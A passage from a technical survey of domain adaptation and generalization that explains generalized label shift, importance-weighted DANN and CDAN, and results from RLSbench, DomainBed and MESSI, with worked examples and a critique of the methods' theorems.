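Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extended the lower bound of Zhao and colleagues to any number of classes and to CDAN. They concluded that both DANN and CDAN are fundamentally flawed when class frequencies differ, and proposed a different goal for the representation:

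P_S(Z|Y=y) = P_T(Z|Y=y), for every class y

They call this condition generalized label shift, which is separation applied to one source and one target. Ordinary label shift requires the images of each class to have the same distribution in both domains, which is false for MNIST and MNIST-M. Generalized label shift requires this only of each class's features.

The condition yields a guarantee on the target error. Let BER be the highest error rate on any single class in the source. (Tachet des Combes and colleagues call it the balanced error rate, although that name usually refers to the average over classes.) If generalized label shift holds, then for any classifier on Z,

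ε_S + ε_T ≤ 2 · BER

The proof uses the fact that each class has the same distribution of Z in both domains, so the classifier makes errors on it at the same rate in both. Each domain's error is an average of these class error rates, weighted by its class frequencies, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The same argument shows that the target error alone is at most BER.

Suppose a classifier misses 40% of sick patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. Its error is 8.5% at a hospital where 10% of patients are sick. At a hospital where 90% are sick, the same classifier on the same features has an error of 36.5%, close to the 40% it would reach if every patient were sick. Because a classifier can have a low overall source error but a high error on a rare class, Tachet des Combes and colleagues weight the classification loss to count every class equally.

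If the condition holds only approximately, a second theorem limits the gap between the two errors:

|ε_S − ε_T| ≤ BER · Σ |P_S(Y=y) − P_T(Y=y)| + 2(K − 1)Δ

Here Δ is the largest difference between domains in how often the classifier mistakes one particular class for another. Unlike the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, this one contains no λ*. But nobody can measure Δ without target labels, so the bound does not remove the basic difficulty.

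### Matching a reweighted source

Without target labels, the developer cannot compare the classes directly. Generalized label shift does have a consequence that involves only the overall distribution of target features. Let w_y be the target frequency of class y divided by its source frequency. Then

P_T(Z) = Σ w_y P_S(Z, Y=y), over all classes y

Weighting each source image by w_y gives the source features the same distribution as the target features. In the two-digit example, each source zero gets a weight of 1/9 and each source one a weight of 9. The discriminator then can't use the digit to predict the domain, so the encoder can keep information about the digit. The reweighted discriminator in CDANN works similarly, but Li and colleagues could count the class frequencies in every domain.

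The weighted match does not by itself guarantee generalized label shift. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that it does if each class has its own region of Z, the same in both domains. The swap of sevens and ones violates this assumption but still passes the weighted test whenever the two digits are equally common within each domain. Their more general theorem bounds the violation of generalized label shift, but the bound includes the target error, which is unknown.

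### Estimating the class frequencies

Computing the weights requires the target's class frequencies, and counting predictions does not estimate them reliably. In the earlier hospital example, 50% of patients at Hospital A are sick and 20% are at Hospital B. At both hospitals, the shadow classifier labels 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones "sick". At Hospital B it therefore labels 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of patients "sick", above the true 20%.

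The classifier's errors at Hospital A provide the correction. Its confusion matrix C gives the share of patients with each combination of prediction and true class:

| Hospital A | Truly sick | Truly healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted sick | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Predicted healthy | 0.10 | 0.40 |

If μ is the list of prediction frequencies at Hospital B, generalized label shift implies μ = Cw, which here gives two equations:

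0.32 = 0.40 w_sick + 0.10 w_healthy

0.68 = 0.10 w_sick + 0.40 w_healthy

The solution is w_sick = 0.4 and w_healthy = 1.6. Multiplying these by the class frequencies at Hospital A, both 0.5, correctly gives 20% sick and 80% healthy. The calculation needs labels only from Hospital A.

The method fails if the disease also looks different at Hospital B. Suppose Hospital B uses the worse scanner from the conditional-shift example, so the classifier labels 60% of sick patients and 40% of healthy ones "sick". It now labels 44% of all patients "sick", and the same equations give an estimated disease rate of 40%, twice the true rate.

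With real data, C and μ contain sampling error, and inverting C can magnify it. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead choose the weights w that minimize ½‖μ − Cw‖², requiring that no weight be negative and that the resulting class frequencies sum to one. They repeat this after every pass through the data and average the new weights with the old ones.

Repeating the estimate can preserve an error instead of correcting it. All weights start at 1. If the encoder learns the three-valued code before the weights change, the classifier makes no source errors and predicts "zero" for 90% of the images in both domains. The equations then return weights of 1, although the correct ones are 1/9 and 9. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove more generally that when the source error is zero and the reweighted features match, the procedure returns the weights that produced the match.

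### IW-DANN and IW-CDAN

The weighted methods, IW-DANN and IW-CDAN, multiply each source image's term in the domain loss by w_y. They differ only in the discriminator's input, which is Z for IW-DANN and the outer product for IW-CDAN.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues created larger differences in class frequency by keeping only 30% of the source images from the first half of the classes. They compared the methods on adaptation between MNIST and USPS digits in both directions, and on VisDA, which has rendered 3D models as the source and photographs as the target. The table gives target accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

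| Images | Source only | DANN | IW-DANN | CDAN | IW-CDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, original | 77.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 95.7 | 95.9 |
| Digits, reduced source | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 88.2 | 93.2 |
| VisDA, original | 48.4 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 65.6 | 66.5 |
| VisDA, reduced source | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 60.2 | 65.8 |

Reducing the source barely affected the source-only network, but it lowered DANN's accuracy by about 10 points on the digits and 9 on VisDA, and CDAN's by between 5 and 8. The weights recovered most of the loss. IW-DANN reached 94.5% and IW-CDAN 94.8% on the reduced digits when they used the true class frequencies instead of estimates, so errors in the estimates lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

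Further tests suggest that the domain loss causes the damage. On the reduced digits, using the true frequencies to weight only DANN's domain loss raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while balancing only the classification loss raised it to 84.5%. Tachet des Combes and colleagues also found that DANN tended to map classes that were more common in the target onto rarer ones. In 100 tasks made from different subsets of the digits, IW-DANN beat DANN every time and IW-CDAN beat CDAN 94 times. The gains were larger when the source and target class frequencies differed more.

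CDAN lost less accuracy than DANN, although the two penalties are equal when the discriminator is optimal. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest that CDAN enforces a weak form of generalized label shift. If so, the advantage comes from how an imperfect discriminator trains.

These accuracies are the best each run reached during training, measured on labelled target images. Tachet des Combes and colleagues reported the best accuracy to be fair to DANN, whose accuracy fell as training continued. But a developer without target labels would not know when to stop training.

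### How RLSbench tests the methods

Garg and colleagues wanted to compare methods without using target labels to choose a model. They also wanted class frequencies to change along with the appearance of each class, which they call relaxed label shift. RLSbench has 14 datasets: eleven of images, one of online comments and two of tables (census and hospital records). These give 56 source-target pairs. In some pairs, the target is a held-out part of the source domain, so only the class frequencies change.

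Garg and colleagues kept the source class frequencies fixed, because a developer can often choose the training data but not the data the model will be used on. For each target, they drew new class frequencies from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of proportions. Its parameters are the original frequencies multiplied by α, and a smaller α produces more extreme lists. With two balanced classes, the share of one class has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15 at α = 10 and 0.41 at α = 0.5. They used the original frequencies and α = 10, 3, 1 and 0.5, with two random draws each. This gave 56 × 5 × 2 = 560 shifts, on which they trained more than 30,000 models.

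The 13 methods include DANN, CDAN, IW-DANN and IW-CDAN. Others, such as FixMatch, have no discriminator. FixMatch uses the network's confident predictions on target images as labels and trains the network to predict the same labels for heavily altered copies of those images.

Garg and colleagues first trained on source data alone, chose the learning rate and regularization that performed best on held-out source data, and used them for every method. They took method-specific settings from earlier work, including a penalty weight of 1 for DANN and CDAN on datasets with pretrained networks. They also used accuracy on held-out source data to decide when to stop training.

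### Mild and severe shifts

When the class frequencies changed little or not at all, the adaptation methods often beat source-only training. On images and tables, shifts down to α = 3 had little effect on them. At α = 1 and α = 0.5, nearly all became less accurate, often falling below source-only training. Methods without a discriminator also lost accuracy, so the problem is not specific to adversarial training. On the comments, DANN and IW-DANN lost accuracy as the shift grew, while CDAN and IW-CDAN were less affected.

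Garg and colleagues plot the comparison by severity and report numerical accuracies for these methods only as averages over all severities. The table shows those averages, in percent, for six of the image datasets and for all eleven together. Camelyon contains tissue slides from different hospitals, and FMoW contains satellite images from different years. In CIFAR-100, most targets consist of blurred or otherwise degraded photos, and in Entity30, some targets contain different subtypes of the same classes.

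| Images | Source only | DANN | IW-DANN | CDAN | IW-CDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA | 53.4 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 72.6 | 72.8 |
| Camelyon | 77.0 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 85.5 | 84.3 |
| Office-Home | 59.4 | 66.1 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| Entity30 | 69.8 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 68.5 | 69.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.7 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 74.7 |
| FMoW | 69.0 | 60.1 | 60.3 | 60.8 | 61.1 |
| All eleven | 68.9 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 71.5 |

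DANN and CDAN beat source-only training on six of the eleven image datasets. DANN's average lead of 2.0 points comes mostly from VisDA, and its lead over the other ten datasets averages about half a point. Training the source-only network on augmented copies of its images raised its average accuracy from 66.0% to 68.9%, a larger gain than DANN's. FixMatch had the highest average, at 73.4%.

The weights in IW-DANN and IW-CDAN changed the averages by less than 0.2 points, far less than in the experiments of Tachet des Combes and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from averaging over mild shifts, where the weights have little to correct. Under severe shifts, the weighted versions did better than the unweighted ones but often still did worse than source-only training.

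Garg and colleagues suggest another reason. Large networks trained for many passes can fit every training example regardless of its weight, so weighting the loss may have little lasting effect. The rule for stopping training also differed. When they used target labels to decide when to stop, accuracy rose for all methods, by about 8 points on tabular data and about 2 points on images, which is as large as DANN's average lead on images.

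### Rebalancing the data and reweighting the classifier

Garg and colleagues then added two existing corrections that work with almost any adaptation method. They had not seen the two combined before.

The first rebalances the training data. It samples source examples equally from each true class and target examples equally from each predicted class, updating the predictions at every pass. If the predictions were perfect, both samples would have the same class frequencies, and DANN's constraint would no longer conflict with classification.

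Rebalancing with imperfect predictions only partly evens out the class frequencies. At Hospital B, a fifth of patients are sick, and half of those the shadow classifier labels "sick" are healthy. After rebalancing, about 28% of the target sample is sick instead of 50%.

The second correction adjusts the trained classifier. It estimates the target's class frequencies from the confusion matrix, with a penalty on weights far from 1, and then uses these estimates in Lemberger and Panico's correction for label shift.

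The table gives average accuracy in percent over all severities. Rebalancing the target has no meaning for source-only training, which uses no target data.

| Data | Method | No correction | Reweighted | Rebalanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, eleven sets | Source only | 68.9 | 69.0 | – | – |
| Images, eleven sets | DANN | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.6 | 71.8 |
| Images, eleven sets | CDAN | 71.4 | 72.0 | 72.1 | 72.3 |
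| Toxic comments | Source only | 86.8 | 89.1 | – | – |
| Toxic comments | DANN | 86.6 | 88.8 | 87.1 | 88.8 |
| Toxic comments | CDAN | 86.9 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 88.9 |
| Income | Source only | 77.4 | 80.0 | – | – |
| Income | DANN | 77.2 | 79.5 | 77.4 | 79.4 |
| Income | CDAN | 78.1 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 80.4 |
| Hospital readmission | Source only | 57.6 | 59.0 | – | – |
| Hospital readmission | DANN | 56.4 | 55.1 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
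| Hospital readmission | CDAN | 56.7 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 59.9 |

These averages understate the benefit under severe shift. Garg and colleagues report that the two corrections often add 2 to 10 points of accuracy when class frequencies change a lot, and alter accuracy by less than half a point when the frequencies stay the same. With both corrections, DANN and CDAN outperformed source-only training even under severe shift, and often outperformed IW-DANN and IW-CDAN.

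On the comments and the income data, reweighting accounted for almost all of the gain and helped the source-only classifier about as much as the others, so most of the accuracy lost to label shift can be recovered there without adversarial training. On images, reweighting improved the source-only classifier by only 0.1 points. The adapted classifiers gave better estimates of the class frequencies on images, probably because their features came closer to satisfying generalized label shift.

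The satellite images are a clear exception. The two corrections together lowered DANN from 60.1% to 54.5% and CDAN from 60.8% to 55.2%. Rebalancing caused the drop, since reweighting alone raised each by about a point. One plausible reason is that rebalancing repeats the few images predicted to belong to a rare class, and many of those predictions may be wrong. On VisDA, by contrast, rebalancing raised CDAN from 72.6% to 75.3%.

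No method was best on every type of data. With the corrections, FixMatch was most accurate on images, source-only training was most accurate on comments, and CDAN was most accurate on tables. Garg and colleagues used pretrained networks for several datasets, including ResNet-50 for VisDA and DistilBERT, a small language model, for the comments. Much larger pretrained models might change the ranking because they would predict classes better, and the rebalancing, the frequency estimates and CDAN all depend on those predictions.

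## DomainBed: the strength of the constraint across image benchmarks

In RLSbench, every adaptation method could train on unlabelled target images. In domain generalization the developer has none, so DANN and CDANN can only match the training domains with one another. Any benefit then depends on whether the match extends to an unseen domain. DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark, tests this by comparing both methods with ordinary training (ERM) under the same conditions.

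### How DomainBed tests the methods

DomainBed has seven datasets. Two consist of altered MNIST digits, and the other five contain real images.

| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 strengths of the link between color and label | 2 | 70,000 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles | 10 | 70,000 |
| VLCS | 4 photo collections | 5 | 10,729 |
| PACS | 4 styles of image | 7 | 9,991 |
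| Office-Home | 4 styles of image | 65 | 15,588 |
| Terra Incognita | 4 locations of wildlife cameras | 10 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | 6 styles of image | 345 | 586,575 |

Each domain serves as the target in turn, and the networks train on the others. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a small network for the digits and a pretrained ResNet-50 for everything else. They also applied random crops, flips and color changes to the real training images, and converted 10% of them to grayscale.

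DomainBed trained 20 networks with randomly drawn settings for each method and target. The penalty weight λ for DANN and CDANN ranged from 0.01 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, so about half the draws were below 1. The search also varied the learning rates and the number of discriminator steps per encoder step, from 1 to 8. DomainBed repeated the entire study twice more with new random choices, for a total of 45,900 networks. The error bars therefore reflect random variation in the search for settings as well as in training.

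This effort made ordinary training a much stronger baseline than it had been in earlier papers. It reached 85.7% accuracy on PACS, compared with 65.3% in Li and colleagues' experiments with AlexNet. On PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Rotated MNIST, it beat the best earlier results by 0.8 to 2.0 points.

### Gains and losses on each dataset

The table gives target accuracy in percent, averaged over the targets in each dataset, with standard errors over the three repetitions. The results use the settings that performed best on held-out images from the training domains.

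| Images | Ordinary training | DANN | CDANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.5 ± 0.3 | 51.9 ± 0.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 97.9 ± 0.1 | 98.0 ± 0.0 |
| VLCS | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 78.7 ± 0.3 | 78.2 ± 0.4 |
| PACS | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 84.6 ± 1.1 | 82.8 ± 1.5 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 65.4 ± 0.6 | 65.6 ± 0.5 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 ± 0.4 | 48.4 ± 0.5 | 47.6 ± 0.8 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 ± 0.2 | 38.4 ± 0.0 | 38.9 ± 0.1 |
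| Average | 67.0 | 66.4 | 66.1 |

With only three repetitions, a difference between two methods has to be nearly three times its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The losses on DomainNet are more than ten times their standard error. The losses on Office-Home fall just short of the threshold, but both adversarial methods did worse than ordinary training on all four of its targets. DANN's lead of 1.3 points on VLCS is just above the threshold.

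The remaining differences on real images could be noise. Most of CDANN's 2.9-point deficit on PACS comes from the sketches, where its accuracy had a standard error of 3.9 points. Differences between DANN and CDANN are also mostly within the noise, so conditioning on the true class brought no general advantage here.

The clearest losses occurred on the two datasets with the most classes. Chen and colleagues found that DANN weakens the features that separate similar classes, and these features matter more with 345 classes than with five. CDANN has a further difficulty on DomainNet, where a typical batch holds 32 images from each of five training domains, so the discriminator seldom receives the same class from two domains at once. The DomainBed experiments don't directly support either explanation, and two datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

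The constraint may not explain the whole accuracy gap either. About a quarter of the draws had λ below 0.1, where the discriminator should have little influence on the encoder. Yet when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the best settings with target labels, DANN reached only 38.3% on DomainNet and CDANN 38.9%, compared with 41.6% for ordinary training. Both adversarial methods had their own optimizer settings, which could affect accuracy at any λ. They also had more settings to tune, so 20 random draws covered them less thoroughly.

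### Choosing the penalty weight without target data

A developer who cannot test on the target needs another way to choose λ. DomainBed compares three:

- Training-domain validation holds back 20% of the images from each training domain and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on them.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains on all but one of the training domains and tests on the one left out. It repeats this for each training domain, picks the settings with the best average, and retrains on all of them.
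- Oracle selection uses labelled images from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to compare methods, but include it to show what better selection could achieve. They allowed one test per combination of settings, at the end of training.

The table separates Colored MNIST from the other six datasets, because it accounts for much of the variation.

| Selection | Images | Ordinary training | DANN | CDANN |
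|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | Six datasets | 69.5 | 68.9 | 68.5 |
| Leave one domain out | Six datasets | 68.7 | 66.6 | 66.0 |
| Oracle | Six datasets | 70.7 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| Training domains | Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| Leave one domain out | Colored MNIST | 34.2 | 29.0 | 31.1 |
| Oracle | Colored MNIST | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.0 |

Validation on the training domains tends to favor a small λ. To see why, let L₁ and P₁ be the classification loss and the invariance penalty of the best model at weight λ₁, and L₂ and P₂ those at a larger weight λ₂. Each model is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

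L₁ + λ₁P₁ ≤ L₂ + λ₁P₂

L₂ + λ₂P₂ ≤ L₁ + λ₂P₁

Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(P₂ − P₁) ≤ 0, so P₂ ≤ P₁. The first line then gives L₁ ≤ L₂, so a larger weight cannot lower the classification loss on the training domains. With plenty of data, the larger weight will therefore do no better on held-out images from those domains, even if it would help on the target.

The argument assumes unlimited data and perfect training. With few images, a penalty can reduce overfitting and so improve validation accuracy. When accuracy on the training domains hardly depends on λ, validation selects a weight more or less at random. This may explain why validation in Akuzawa and colleagues' experiments once selected a weight so large that target accuracy dropped sharply.

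On Colored MNIST, the gap between the methods depended on how models were selected. Ordinary training, DANN and CDANN all scored about 52% with training-domain validation. With oracle selection, CDANN reached 62.0%, while DANN stayed level with ordinary training. This agrees with the theory that CDANN's constraint, separation, removes the color, while DANN's constraint, independence, does not. But CDANN was still far from the 75% that a classifier using only the digit would reach.

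Leave-one-domain-out validation cannot usefully tune λ on Colored MNIST, although it seems better suited to the problem because it tests each model on an unfamiliar domain. The dataset has three domains, so holding out one as the target and another for validation leaves only one for training. The discriminator then has no domains to tell apart, and λ has no useful effect on the validation score. The final λ is therefore largely random, which may explain why DANN and CDANN had standard errors of about 8 points, compared with 1.2 for ordinary training.

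VLCS is the only real dataset on which DANN and CDANN clearly improved accuracy. With oracle selection, DANN reached 80.1% and CDANN 80.2%, compared with 77.8% for ordinary training. With training-domain validation, the gain was about half as large for DANN and about a third as large for CDANN. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalization method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings.

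### A bound for a target nobody has seen

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues includes the distance between source and target. In domain generalization, DANN instead reduces the distances between the sources, which do not appear in the bound. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, extended an earlier result to find out when reducing these distances is justified.

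Let P₁, …, P_k be the sources and T the target, and give each source a weight φ_i, with the weights summing to 1. Applying the original bound to each source and averaging gives

ε_T(h) ≤ Σ φ_i λ*_i + Σ φ_i ε_i(h) + ½ Σ φ_i d(P_i, T)

where λ*_i is the lowest joint error on source i and the target. The divergence obeys the triangle inequality, so d(P_i, T) is at most d(P_i, S) + d(S, T) for any distribution S. Suppose that S is close enough to the sources to satisfy

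Σ φ_i d(P_i, S) ≤ max d(P_i, P_j), over all pairs of sources

Then

ε_T(h) ≤ Σ φ_i λ*_i + Σ φ_i ε_i(h) + ½ min d(S, T) + ½ max d(P_i, P_j)

where the minimum is over every S that meets the condition. The last term contains the distances that DANN reduces, so the bound does give a reason to match the sources.

Any mixture of the sources meets the condition, and Sicilia and colleagues show that other distributions do too. S only has to be no farther from any source than the two most distant sources are from each other. For example, suppose the classifiers are thresholds on a line and the two sources are uniform on (0, 2) and (2, 4). The sources do not overlap, so the distance between them is 2, the maximum. A uniform distribution on (1, 3) is not a mixture of the two, but its distance from each is only 1. If the target is uniform on (1, 3), S can equal the target, so the term min d(S, T) is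 zero.

However, the condition becomes stricter as DANN succeeds. Bringing the sources together reduces the last term, but it also leaves fewer distributions S to choose from, so the distance from S to the target can grow. If the sources coincide, S must match them, and the third term is half the distance from the sources to the target, a distance that training does not control.

The bound also assumes that the λ*_i stay small after encoding. Sicilia and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, for the reasons Zhao, Johansson and their colleagues gave, but they do not consider such cases.

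To keep the sources varied during training, DANNCE alters half the images before each DANN step. It makes five small changes to each of these images so that the discriminator can recognize its domain more easily, while a second term in the objective keeps the predicted class probabilities nearly the same. The table gives average target accuracy in percent over three runs.

| Images | Network | Ordinary training | DANN | DANNCE |
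|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | AlexNet | 71.9 | 74.5 | 75.1 |
| PACS | ResNet-18 | 78.7 | 80.8 | 81.7 |
| Office-Home | ResNet-18 | 65.3 | 65.6 | 65.8 |

DANNCE leads DANN by 0.2 to 0.9 points, but without error bars this is weak evidence that it is better. DANN's lead over ordinary training on PACS is larger, but the version of DANN tested there also includes an extra loss on the entropy of the predictions, so the discriminator may not account for the whole gain. DANN had no such lead on PACS in DomainBed, which used a larger network and a carefully tuned baseline.

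### Locating the error

A low accuracy on the target does not reveal which part of the model failed. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, separate the causes by comparing four error rates:

- the model's error on the training domains,
- the lowest target error that any classifier can reach on the model's features,
- the target error of the classifier that works best on the training and target domains together,
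- the model's actual target error.

The training error measures underfitting, and each increase from one rate to the next measures a different failure. If the second rate is much higher than the training error, the encoder has not separated the target classes. A large increase at the third rate means the classes are separate within every domain, but their positions differ between domains. A large increase at the last rate means a single classifier would have worked in every domain, but training found a different one. Computing these rates requires target labels, so they can be used to diagnose a method but not to tune it.

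In the example from Mahajan and colleagues, the feature x₁ satisfies separation in two training domains. The trained classifier uses a threshold of 1.5, which makes no training errors but misclassifies 37.5% of target examples. A threshold of 0 would make no errors on the target, so the encoder lost none of the information needed to classify it. If the two training domains and the target have equal weight, the best single threshold for all three is 1, which misclassifies 25% of target examples. Misaligned classes therefore account for 25 percentage points of the target error, and the choice of classifier accounts for the other 12.5.

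Galstyan and colleagues also measure how well a classifier can recognize the domain from the features, first among the training domains and then with the target included. This classifier has the same form as the one that predicts the label, so the measure leaves out domain information that the label classifier could not use.

On Colored MNIST, most methods failed because their features became invariant across the training domains but not on the target. On the tissue slides in Camelyon17, the features did become more invariant in all domains, including the target, but this made them worse at separating the target's classes.

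They prove that if separation holds across the training and target domains together, a classifier with no training errors makes no target errors. This matches the guarantee of Tachet des Combes and colleagues. A model that fits its training data perfectly but makes errors on the target must therefore violate separation once the target is included, even if it satisfies separation across the training domains.

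Galstyan and colleagues also report that adjusting only the classifier on fixed features improved accuracy considerably, even with basic methods. They suggest learning rich features first and then looking for a classifier that works across domains, which does not require the encoder to discard anything.

### Raising the penalty on PACS

DomainBed selects one λ per run, so its averages do not show how accuracy changes with the strength of the constraint. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*. Their method, MESSI, has six small networks called experts and a router that sets how much each expert contributes for a given image. Like CDANN, its invariance penalty compares features of the same class between training domains. It measures the distance between them by optimal transport instead of using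 a discriminator, which avoids the instability of adversarial training.

The table shows results on one split of PACS as the penalty weight increases. The second column is the accuracy of a separate classifier that predicts the domain from the features within each class. With three training domains, guessing gives 33.3%.

| Penalty weight | Domain recognized (%) | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
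| 0 | 93.4 ± 0.9 | 89.2 ± 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 92.5 ± 1.0 | 89.2 ± 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 89.5 ± 1.1 | 91.7 ± 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 80.1 ± 1.6 | 89.2 ± 1.1 |
| 1 | 75.5 ± 1.9 | 84.1 ± 1.4 |
| 10 | 34.6 ± 2.2 | 16.1 ± 2.8 |

Target accuracy peaks at a weight of 0.01, where the domain is still almost as easy to recognize as without a penalty, so strict invariance does not explain the improvement. The peak is uncertain because it is 2.5 points above the result without a penalty and the errors are about a point. Three of the six accuracies are also exactly 89.24%, which would be unlikely on a large test set.

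The decline at large weights is much bigger than the errors. At a weight of 10, domain information has nearly vanished, but so has class information, since guessing among seven classes would give 14.3% accuracy.

Separation does not force this collapse, because a representation that encodes only the class satisfies separation. A constant representation also satisfies it and is easier to reach. The penalty uses squared distances between features, so the network can lower the penalty by shrinking all features towards a single point. The sweep shows how this penalty fails at high weights, but an adversarial penalty might fail differently, because a discriminator could compensate for the shrinking by rescaling its input.

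### Aligning all domains or only some

Nguyen and colleagues believe the problem comes from requiring all domains to match. Some features may predict the class in only some domains, so MESSI lets each expert match only the classes and domains the router sends to it. They tested this on PACS with the same architecture throughout.

| Version | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No alignment, classification loss only | 89.1 ± 0.3 |
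| All domains aligned within each class | 87.1 ± 0.2 |
| Randomly chosen classes and domains aligned | 87.0 ± 0.1 |
| MESSI without two of its router losses | 89.0 ± 0.2 |
| MESSI | 90.9 ± 0.7 |

MESSI's selective alignment raised accuracy from 86.9% to 90.9% when combined with its extra losses, which influence how the router uses the experts and keep the experts different from one another. With the same losses, aligning all domains gave about the same accuracy as no alignment. The model that aligned all domains did score two points lower than another model without alignment, but that model also lacked the extra losses, so the losses alone may explain the gap.

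Nguyen and colleagues also offer a proof that alignment costs more as the number of domains grows. They consider the representation that maximizes

I(Z;Y) − λ Σ I(Z;E | Y, E ∈ {i, j}), over all pairs of training domains i and j

A new domain adds pairs to the sum, and every term is at least zero, so the objective's maximum cannot rise. If the best representation satisfies separation exactly, the sum is zero and the objective equals I(Z;Y). The theorem's conclusion is that the label information in Z cannot rise as domains are added.

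This is true of any maximum under added constraints, and it does not mean that the information falls. If the image determines the class, setting Z = Y satisfies separation for any number of domains and loses no information about the class.

The proof also assumes that adding a domain leaves I(Z;Y) unchanged. Suppose two training domains each contain 90% zeros and 10% ones. Then Z = Y carries 0.469 bits about the digit. Adding two domains with the reverse proportions balances the pooled data, so Z = Y now carries 1 bit while still satisfying separation. The theorem therefore holds only if I(Z;Y) is computed on the same data before and after the addition.

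Target error does not necessarily rise even when label information falls. On the original Colored MNIST, separation removed the color, which made predictions worse on the training domains but much better on the test domain. The theorem covers only the training domains, so it can't be used to tell this case from one in which the lost feature was useful on the test domain.

A second proof uses four domains and two features. The first feature equals the label in two domains and is noise in the others, and the second feature does the reverse. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a representation that satisfies separation across all four domains must suppress at least one of the features, while separate experts can keep both. But if the features and the label are each +1 or −1 and the noise is a fair coin flip, the sum of the two features satisfies separation in all four domains and gives 75% accuracy.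 No classifier can do better from the two features alone, because they look the same in every domain and a router could not use them to identify which one equals the label.

### More training domains

The experimental evidence on the number of domains is stronger than the theorem. Nguyen and colleagues combined the rotations and colors of the two MNIST benchmarks to create many domains, then trained on 3 to 17 of them, keeping the total number of images fixed. In the target domain, the digits are upright and their color is unrelated to the label. Because a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, no classifier can be expected to exceed 75% accuracy.

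The table gives the target accuracy, in percent, of MESSI and CORAL. CORAL penalizes differences in the mean and covariance of the features between domains.

| Method | Penalty weight | Best accuracy | With 17 domains | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 1 | 72.0 | 69.4 | 2.6 |
| CORAL | 10 | 71.6 | 68.8 | 2.9 |
| CORAL | 100 | 70.1 | 66.5 | 3.6 |
| CORAL | 250 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 5.1 |
| CORAL | 500 | 67.7 | 59.8 | 7.9 |
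| MESSI | 0.01 | 75.3 | 73.5 | 1.9 |

With only three training domains, every method scored about 51%, close to chance. Accuracy rose as more domains made it possible to separate shape from color, peaked at 9 or 11 domains for CORAL, and then declined, with larger declines under stronger penalties. Since the five CORAL versions differ only in penalty weight, this is good evidence that a strong penalty became more harmful as the number of domains grew.

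The penalty may not be responsible for the whole decline. Each domain supplies fewer images when there are more domains, and the comparison doesn't include a network trained without a penalty, whose accuracy might also have fallen. CORAL compares all images in a domain rather than images of the same class, so it is closer to DANN than to CDANN, and the theorem about separation doesn't apply to it. Like MESSI, it has no discriminator.

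### DANN as a baseline in 2026

Nguyen and colleagues also compare MESSI with older methods, including DANN, on four DomainBed datasets. They selected models with DomainBed's training-domain method, so their figures should resemble those of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. The table gives both sets in percent. DeiT-S is a small pretrained transformer, a newer type of network than ResNet-50.

| Method and network | Source of figures | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet |
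|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 85.7 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 |
| Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | Nguyen and colleagues | 83.8 | 66.6 | 47.2 | 41.6 |
| DANN, ResNet-50 | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 84.6 | 65.4 | 48.4 | 38.4 |
| DANN, ResNet-50 | Nguyen and colleagues | 79.4 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary training, DeiT-S | Nguyen and colleagues | 86.2 | 72.2 | 42.0 | 47.3 |
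| MESSI, DeiT-S | Nguyen and colleagues | 90.9 | 76.1 | 49.3 | 48.6 |

Accuracy with ordinary training differs by at most two points between DomainBed and the 2026 comparison, but DANN's accuracy is 5 to 10 points lower in the 2026 comparison. The method has not changed, so the difference must come from the implementation or the settings. DANN lowers accuracy by 4 to 10 points on every dataset in the 2026 comparison, but by only 0 to about 3 points in DomainBed.

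Changing the network had a larger effect than DANN's penalty did in DomainBed. Without any invariance penalty, DeiT-S was more than five points better than ResNet-50 on Office-Home and DomainNet, but five points worse on Terra Incognita. MESSI improved on DeiT-S on all four datasets, but it took about twelve times as long to train as ResNet-50 with ordinary training.

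## Removing an unwanted attribute from chest X-ray and reward models

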